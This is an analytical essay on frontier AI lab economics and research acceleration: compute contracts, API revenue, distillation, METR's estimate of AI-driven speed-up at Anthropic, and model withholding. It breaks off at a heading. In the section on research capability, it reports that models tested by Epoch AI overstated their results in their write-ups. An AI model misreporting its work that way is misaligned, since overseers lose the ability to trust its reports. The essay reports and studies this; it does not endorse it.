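Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies that also build AI could "prioritize their own compute needs" and can learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes two defences. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the chips. Rent for the first leases comes to $125.2 billion over five years.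 Anthropic Direct would make the company less dependent on cloud companies, though some of the chips would still come from Google and Broadcom.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's board once had the right to decide when the company had built AGI. A declaration would have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable technology it was paying for, so OpenAI had a reason to declare early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute any declaration. The Information later reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as AI capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. This definition might include a very useful but narrow system, and it would exclude a true AGI that its owner never sold.

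The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27 per cent. An independent panel of experts must now confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and in exchange Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, and the right of first refusal was all that remained of that arrangement.

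Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress, up to a fixed total. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft no longer shares revenue from the OpenAI models it hosts. Under these terms, a declaration of AGI would not end the payments or Microsoft's rights to the models. If OpenAI built AGI in 2029, Microsoft would have the right to use it for about three years.

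### Whether a landlord could starve a tenant

If Google came to believe that Anthropic was one year from AGI and DeepMind was two, it would have a strong motive to slow Anthropic down.

Switching off capacity that Anthropic already rents would be Google's crudest method and probably its least likely. It would breach the contract, free Anthropic from what remained of its $121.3 billion minimum, and reduce the value of Google's shares in Anthropic. Google could bear these losses. Spread evenly, the minimum is worth about $16.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of Google's capital spending. If Google were convinced that AGI was at stake, it might well accept the losses, and damages awarded by a court two years later would not restore the computing power Anthropic had lost.

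Google could do almost as much harm by refusing to sell Anthropic more compute. A lab that quadruples its compute every year needs sixteen times its present capacity in two years, so today's contracts secure only a small part of what it will want. Anthropic has secured some of its future supply by booking a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity, from Google and other providers, for 2028 to 2031. Google could also deliver capacity late on purpose. Data centres often run late for innocent reasons, so Anthropic would struggle to prove that a particular delay was deliberate.

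How badly this would hurt a lab depends on how much of its computing power comes from one supplier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Amazon's Trainium chips provided nearly half of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. Amazon builds models too, but it is further from the frontier than Google and has less reason to fear that a customer will build AGI first. Oracle, OpenAI's largest supplier by contract value, does not build frontier models.

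Competition between cloud providers gives labs that rent chips some protection. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft would want the business and would have their own stakes in the company to protect, but they might not have spare chips. The rental price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and chips are booked 12 to 18 months ahead. A lab that lost a major supplier could therefore spend a year paying premium prices for whatever chips it could find, which would be long enough to lose a close race.

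SpaceX has the clearest legal means of cutting off a competitor. It can end its agreements to supply Anthropic with computing capacity on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027, and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, has his own models to train. At full delivery, the capacity would cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as its entire compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. But if the unnamed customer is Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported, it provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in that quarter. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic, rather than SpaceX, to end the agreements, because Anthropic pays more for this capacity than for any other and plans to replace short-term compute as its own leased facilities open.

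In May 2026 SpaceX, a large technology firm with its own frontier laboratory, rented the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre to a competitor, Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had been using at the end of 2025. SpaceX was expanding a second site at the time, so its own laboratory did not necessarily end up with less computing power, but it still chose to rent out the chips rather than use them itself.

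## How selling access pays for larger models

An API-selling lab could reach AGI by repeating a cycle in which a good model brings in revenue, the revenue attracts investment, and both pay for a larger model. Anthropic gets its money from customers who want its current models and from investors who expect the next ones to sell better. SpaceX, a competitor, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic because Anthropic could pay more than $1 billion a month for it.

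Anthropic has grown faster than any other lab by selling access to its models. It raised $124 million in its first big funding round in 2021 and had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Sacra. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), which cites the company's amended filing. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

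Customers react to the quality of models within months. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of three successive Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's growth rose from about 18 per cent to nearly 50 per cent over the same two quarters, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits its newer models and business products. A lab whose models fall behind can therefore lose revenue just when it needs money to catch up.

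### The research budget

A lab's yearly research budget is roughly

*B* = *gR* + *K*

where *R* is revenue, *g* is the gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers) and *K* is new capital from investors and lenders. This somewhat overstates what reaches researchers, because sales and administration come out of the same money.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
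| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Latest run-rate revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The adjusted result leaves out some costs, which for Anthropic are staff pay in shares and charitable donations. With those included, Anthropic lost $567 million in the quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud partners differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's.

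Anthropic does not publish a gross margin that can be used directly in the formula. Before the company's accounts became public, PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, estimated the margin for the second quarter at about 44 per cent. That looks low, because it implies that serving customers cost 56 per cent of revenue, while Anthropic's whole compute bill for the quarter, including research, was only 48 per cent. The estimate can be right only if cloud partners' commissions and other non-compute costs of sale came to at least 8 per cent of revenue.

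Even at 44 per cent, revenue of $81 billion a year would leave Anthropic about $36 billion. Its two big private funding rounds of 2026 and its share sale brought in about $187 billion more, so

*B* = 0.44 × 81 + 187 ≈ $223 billion

No sensible company would spend all of that in a year. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised before the share sale. Spreading the new capital over four years gives a budget of about $82 billion a year. If the true margin were 54 per cent, the budget would be about $90 billion a year.

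OpenAI depends much more on investors. If half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes on serving users, as in 2025, and its fourth-quarter revenue matches its run rate, its gross margin for the year will be about 28 per cent. At that margin, revenue of $50 billion would contribute $14 billion to research. The margins reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) imply that OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter were $20.9 billion, an annual rate of $84 billion. Even if those costs stopped rising, OpenAI would need about $34 billion a year from investors or lenders on revenue of $50 billion.

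OpenAI's recent growth has come mainly from businesses. According to 孙, its business revenue doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue rose 20 per cent, leaving the two about equal. Business revenue must therefore have risen from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion, an increase that made up three-quarters of the company's growth. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its business revenue comes from the API, so the API could account for anything up to about half of total revenue.

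### Profits earned elsewhere

Google's advertising alone brings in nearly five times Anthropic's revenue, and Google plans capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's share of Google's existing compute at 46 per cent. If DeepMind gets the same share of the new capacity, about $92 billion of that spending is for DeepMind. On the same assumption, Meta's laboratory would get about $70 billion, half of Meta's planned spending.

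These figures are close to Anthropic's $82 billion, but they include some chips that serve Gemini's users, while Anthropic's figure is what remains after serving customers. However, Google pays much less per chip than a lab that rents, and it can use the chips for several years. DeepMind probably still has the larger research budget, but the gap is far smaller than one would guess from the two companies' revenues.

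Large technology firms also no longer pay for all their AI spending out of profits. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank finding that most of the big American cloud companies had negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning their operations brought in less cash than they spent on data centres and other capital projects. They are borrowing to cover the difference. The bank cites forecasts that the largest American technology firms' capital spending will total $5.5 trillion by 2030.

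Google is still in a safer position than a lab such as OpenAI, which could not expect its investors to be patient through two or three disappointing models. DeepMind could survive them because Google's lenders can count on advertising revenue, which does not depend on Gemini being the best model.

### Customers and researchers need the same chips

A chip being used to answer customers' questions cannot run experiments at the same time. This problem is especially large for OpenAI because more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing.

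The usual reply is that selling access pays for more chips than serving customers uses. At a gross margin of 44 per cent, every dollar Anthropic spends on serving customers brings in $1.79, so it can spend one dollar on serving the next customers and 79 cents on research. A lab that refused to sell could use all its chips for research today but could afford far fewer next year.

This works well only if the lab can buy more chips at a reasonable price. Because Anthropic books capacity so far ahead, an unexpected rise in demand can force it to take chips from researchers or pay short-term prices. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar went to compute. Some of that compute was for research, so the new sales may have been more profitable than this implies, but they still left much less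 for other purposes than the average margin suggests.

### Distillation and open-weight competitors

Anyone who can buy a model's answers can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. The copier sends the teacher model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains a student model to produce similar ones. The copier can reproduce much of the teacher's skill at reasoning or coding this way, without having the teacher's parameters or repeating the research that produced that skill.

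DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025. It used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller open-weight models on them. One of these models, built on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead of on R1's examples.

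Buying that many examples from a competitor would be cheap. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $80,000. Labs forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs and close the accounts of those they catch, but closing accounts also loses them revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, though it is not known how much of that involved distillation.

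Distillation is unlikely to make the copier first to AGI, because the copier can only learn from a model that already exists and is on sale. Distillation matters more for how long a lab can charge a high price. A lab can protect its best model by keeping it off the market, but it then gives up the revenue from selling access.

Open-weight models push prices down even when nobody has copied anything. In July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. American hosting companies such as Fireworks sell access to it on American servers and keep none of the customer's data, which removes one common objection to using a Chinese model. These companies did not pay to develop Kimi K3, so competition between them can push its price close to the cost of running it. An API-selling lab therefore cannot earn much margin on a model that is no better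 than Kimi K3.

So far the labs' revenue has kept growing despite price cuts. Sacra reports Anthropic's own estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage and no price cuts, its revenue would have grown by 52 per cent instead of 47. Customers still pay a premium for the best models. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, five times its price for Sonnet 5.5.

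The labs are also undercutting their own prices and each other's. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 30 September, and reports that Sol matched Astra on a test of complex software engineering at about a fifth of the cost per task. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. Lower prices need not shrink a lab's research budget if customers use far more, but the lab can charge a high price for each model only briefly, so it has to keep developing better ones to maintain its margin.

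### The share falls of autumn 2026

For a lab that loses money, the supply of new capital matters more than the gross margin. That supply came into doubt in November 2026, when American shares fell sharply after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a 4.4 per cent fall in the S&P 500. The technology-heavy Nasdaq was by then more than 10 per cent below its peak, and later that month it fell another 10 per cent in its worst week since 2020. Croucher blames rising interest rates more than any loss of faith in AI, since Nvidia had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year.

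Anthropic sold its shares that same week at $83 each, above the expected range. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 and were trading at around $95 by mid-afternoon. The largest share offering in history succeeded during the Nasdaq's worst week in six years. Investors were therefore still funding frontier labs, although they had become more selective.

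OpenAI is more exposed. It is still raising money, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the first $11 billion of the round would cover about three months of losses at the third-quarter rate. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook for the quarter. OpenAI had given investors roughly the same figure for the end of September. If both figures measure the same thing, its revenue hardly grew in those two months.

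Anthropic has enough cash to get through a short period without new funding, but a longer one would be harder to survive. As of September, customers had contracted to pay it only $13.8 billion in the future, a tiny fraction of what it had promised to pay its suppliers. In its prospectus, the company told investors it could not assure them that its revenue would "continue to grow at all".

Investors are already paying for rapid growth. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion made sense only if the company had revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent. To reach that range, revenue would have to grow by roughly 45 to 55 per cent a year from October's run rate. The November valuation was more than 50 per cent higher than May's.

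A crash would help a lab with cash in one way, by making new computing capacity cheaper, but the lab would still owe the old price on capacity it had already booked. The large technology firms would probably suffer least, since they could cut their spending and wait. OpenAI would have to cut research soon after its investors stopped funding it.

### Would slow sales hold back a leading lab?

Some critics of fast AI scenarios argue that AGI will come from an ecosystem of firms rather than from one lab. They criticise scenarios such as *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in which a single lab pulls far ahead by using its models to speed up its own research. They argue that such a lab would first need vast amounts of compute, which it could afford only by selling a lot of AI. They think selling AI is hard because businesses need other firms to adapt the models to their work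 and because competition keeps prices low. Slow sales would limit the lab's compute, which would slow its research and delay better models that might sell faster.

The scenario's revenue prediction has held up badly for OpenAI. It drew on a forecast by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, that OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027, and OpenAI is only halfway there. But Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to about $80 billion in the first ten months of 2026, and it could pass $100 billion well before mid-2027 even if growth slowed further.

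The critics were more accurate about prices. FutureSearch forecast that OpenAI would sell software engineering agents for $10,000 a month and research agents for $20,000. Competition has instead driven prices down quickly. Anthropic's most expensive personal subscription costs $200 a month, although heavy users can spend far more by paying per token.

Labs depend on other firms to reach customers. Two consultancies show how this works: Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 of its staff, and PwC builds it into work for clients. Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to training and supporting such partners. A lab that tries to keep more of the profit can lose some of their business. After Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI.

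A single lab, rather than an ecosystem, could still build AGI even if it depends on investors, chip suppliers and consultants. Their money and cooperation affect how fast the lab can move, and they might use that influence to demand more products and less research. But every lab that relies on sales faces the same pressures, so they do not stop one such lab from getting ahead of another. They do give Google an advantage, because it has its own chips, its own customers and another source of income.

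### Whether customers' use improves the models

Selling access might also help a lab by giving it data that competitors lack. Search engines have long used people's clicks to improve the ranking of later results. If language models improved with use in the same way, the lab with the most users would pull steadily ahead.

The labs can train on much less of this data than one would expect from their sales. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on what business customers send through the API, because few companies would send their code or contracts if they did. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, many paid by businesses, so a large part of the work its customers pay for is unavailable for training. Both companies can train on the conversations of consumers who have not opted out, which gives OpenAI far more data than Anthropic.

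Consumers' reactions are also a risky guide. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favoured answers people liked over better ones.

Labs probably learn more from seeing where their models fail. When thousands of programmers use a coding agent, the developer finds out which tasks it abandons and can write new exercises and tests for them without copying anyone's code. This gives API-selling labs an advantage over a secret government project or a start-up with no product, but little over Google, whose Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. A larger audience also hasn't kept OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026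 even though OpenAI had far more users.

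## Using the best models inside the company to speed up research

Researchers at the leading labs use new models before customers can. This internal deployment may matter more for AGI than anything the labs learn from customers. If a lab's models can do part of the work of building better models, which is called automated AI research, the lab improves faster than you would expect from its spending. If two labs started level, with the same chips and budget, but one worked twice as fast, after a year it would be ahead by a year of the other's progress. Nobody would have predicted that lead by comparing their chips or revenue.

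Anthropic has published the most about how much its own models speed up work inside the company. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

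Outsiders disagree about what these numbers mean. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated that eight times the code implies more than twice the effective research output per person, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a stricter test, in which AI help must be as valuable as letting staff do four hours of work in every hour, across everything they do, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had met this test.

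### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff can feel more productive without their models improving any faster, so METR examined how fast the models were improving. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that takes no payment from the companies it studies. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

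The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating each from the day most employees could use it.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
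| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back.

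All of this concerns well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) doubts that the result carries over to messier work. Readers also cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The estimate also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company meets it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of AI research is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company already has.

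Anthropic's public account of the speed-up was more reassuring than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's public August risk report, which put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

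In September Anthropic began publishing its own measures with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a snapshot of how much AI research its models perform, how well staff oversee them, and how it divides its compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the first measure, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The record is so short that this extrapolation is weak evidence by itself. The public has only Anthropic's own account of how it divides its compute. METR had planned to check how much went to capabilities and how much to safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through.

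### Is AI the cause?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, makes the best objection to METR's reading by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024 but did in late 2025, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may simply have made the same switch to reasoning models a year later.

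Epoch AI's data fit the first half of this argument, since the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 onwards as it had before. METR's figure falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, which also fits, because Anthropic would have been catching up with a pace that others had already set. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, but claims that AI now explains most of it. The evidence for that claim is largely redacted.

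Another commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph assuming that the first Mythos model was a one-off jump. On that assumption, the pace after the jump was 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier pace, which is still an acceleration but well short of a doubling. dprkay also noted that two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR named hiring as one of the biggest factors.

The next year of scores should help show whether better models are speeding up the research that produces their successors. If they are, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper, whereas a one-off change in training method would leave it steeper but straight. For now, it seems safe to say that Anthropic is improving considerably faster than in 2024, partly because of AI. The 80 per cent figure is METR's informed guess.

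### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI really has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than two. Cotra's argument starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The growth rates of the two therefore add up:

*g* = *c* + *a*

where *g* is overall progress, *c* is growth in training compute and *a* is growth in algorithmic efficiency. If *g* doubles while *c* stays the same, *a* has to rise to 2(*c* + *a*) − *c*, or *c* + 2*a*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times its old value. When compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must triple. When algorithms contributed twice as much, it must rise two and a half times. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

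Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In the simplest economic model, which treats the two as equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, speeding up discovery two to three times therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

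A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher gets through ten days' work in a day, which is much harder than hiring nine more people. A benchmark index is weak evidence for so large a claim. Someone who finds the speed-up implausible can instead conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### What the models still cannot do

Direct tests of AI models as researchers have produced less impressive results. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test that asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method.

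*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another test, in which agents had six days to work on the central question of each of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Anthropic's tests give more favourable results. In one, a model has to make the training code for a small AI system run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 52 times faster. In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent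 in about a week.

The 97 per cent result was judged against a week's work by two people, and the 15 per cent result against a method already shown to work. The first is an easier standard, which may explain part of the difference. In Anthropic's experiment, people also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

This is consistent with METR's report that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. A lab can double its pace while people still choose the ideas, as long as models can build and test those ideas quickly. How much further the pace can rise depends on whether models learn to choose ideas well. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. A judge model rated suggestions from the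 best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and those from the best model of April 2026 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had erred, the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Better algorithms and the firms with the most chips

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders had usually guessed.

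A total of 10²⁶ operations is surprisingly little for a leading lab. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. All the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate, could have done this in two and a half days. A company with 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months, and many companies and governments could afford that.

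Large technology firms lack the methods. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which makes sense if a competitor with enough chips could use the information within months. A large technology firm cannot make up for the missing methods by spending more on one enormous training run, at least not cheaply.

Kaplan's statement also makes Cotra's figures slightly more plausible. If algorithms have contributed far more than compute all along, *c*/*a* is small, and algorithmic progress only has to slightly more than double. Labour would then have to rise four- or fivefold at first, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

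Chips still matter a great deal, because researchers find these methods by running experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods are also worthwhile only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves a tenth of the compute in a small training run and three-quarters in one 100,000 times larger. A lab that can run only small experiments might discard such a design.

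A lab can also get ahead by making its researchers faster. In Cotra's simple model, doubling researchers' speed helps exactly as much as doubling the compute for experiments. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If both labs used the same share of their compute for experiments, Anthropic could have made up the difference by getting a third more work out of the same number of researchers. Anthropic's staff report much larger speed-ups than that, so which lab comes out ahead depends heavily on how much Google's researchers gain from Gemini.

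Little is public about how much Google's models speed up its own research. FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's two thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, and gives about a 30 per cent chance that Google will report crossing one by the end of 2027. Google wrote its own thresholds, so they may be stricter than Anthropic's. If they are comparable, the model card suggests that Google is behind in using AI to speed up research, the one area where being behind could cancel out its lead in chips.

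The advantage of faster researchers could also run out. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that doubling progress without faster growth in compute would show that extra labour can help even without extra chips. But experiments could still become the limit later, as each researcher's agents think of more ideas than the lab can test. The firms with the most chips would then regain their advantage.

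### Whether to sell a model that can do research

A lab with a model that does good AI research could keep it for its own use, most obviously to protect its lead. Competitors that bought access could speed up their own research, even if the terms of service forbade it, and could use the model's answers to train a copy. Once a dollar of compute is worth more to Anthropic in research than the $1.79 it brings in from customers, using that compute to serve customers also leaves the company worse off, though its accounts do not show this.

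A lab might also earn more by using the model itself. If a model can do a $1,000 piece of engineering for $10 of tokens, the customer saves $990, and competition between labs stops the seller from raising its price. A lab that did the engineering itself could charge close to $1,000, but it would need clients and, in fields such as medicine, laboratories and regulatory approval. Even with AGI, a company of a few thousand people can't enter every industry at once, so direct use would probably begin with software or financial trading, where a lab needs little besides the work itself to earn income.

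The third reason is misuse, which is so far the only one that labs give in public. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for securing important software. Criminals with the same model could have searched for the same vulnerabilities.

The first reason for a lab to sell access to its models is to pay for compute, and Anthropic is counting on future sales to do so. For now, a lab can also use AI for research without giving up its customers. According to dprkay, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of usage were using about $7,500 of tokens a day by mid-August. A thousand people at that rate would use about $1.9 billion of tokens a year at list prices, which is less than 4 per cent of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, though the experiments their agents run would add to the total.

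Holding a model back is also pointless if a competitor is about to sell one just as good, because the lab would lose customers and its research lead would disappear anyway. A lab's lead therefore limits how much it can usefully withhold, and faster research increases that lead. If a lab starts one month ahead and works at twice its competitor's speed, after a year it is 13 months ahead, measured at the competitor's pace. It could then sell a model one month better than anything else on the market, keep its customers, and reserve the other 12 months of improvement for its own researchers. This margin would be smaller if competitors sped up too.

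In 2026, labs delayed or restricted model sales much more than they abandoned them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before outsiders did. Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved users, but the related Fable 5.1 is on general sale. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes how the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June. They were back on sale by 1 July.

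The gap between internal and public models has sometimes been small. METR's graph includes several unreleased Anthropic models, and dprkay calculated that two of them differed from public models of the same date by about three weeks' progress. But Mowshowitz points out that without the unreleased models, the graph can be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. So the models customers could buy were no longer a reliable guide to how fast Anthropic was progressing.

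In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A lab holding models back to protect a research lead would be unlikely to adopt that wait. But two weeks is short, and the longer the release pause lasts, the more models the company's researchers will have that the public does not.

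No lab has said it is withholding a model from customers to get ahead of competitors, but a lab doing so would have good reason to cite the risk of misuse instead. A lab nearing AGI will most likely continue to sell good models while keeping its best one in-house for longer than before.

### An API company that keeps its AGI

A lab that keeps its best models for internal research would still be an API-selling lab. The category depends on where a company earns most of its income, and weaker models could supply that income for years. If Anthropic built AGI tomorrow but sold only its existing models, its revenue would still come from access to its own models. Manifold's market implies the same, since its title refers to the company's primary product and does not require the company to sell the AGI itself.

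A lab that uses its best models internally would stop counting as an API-selling lab only if it closed its API or earned more from using the AGI than from selling access to other models. Even then, it would have been an API-selling lab when it built the AGI, and customers would have paid for much of the research. It is reasonable to classify the lab by what it was on the day it first had the system.

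## What large technology firms gain and lose from their size

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for AI research out of their older businesses, even when their models sell badly. All four have money and chips, but in November 2026 only Google had models at the frontier, so those resources alone do not decide the race.

### What size supplies

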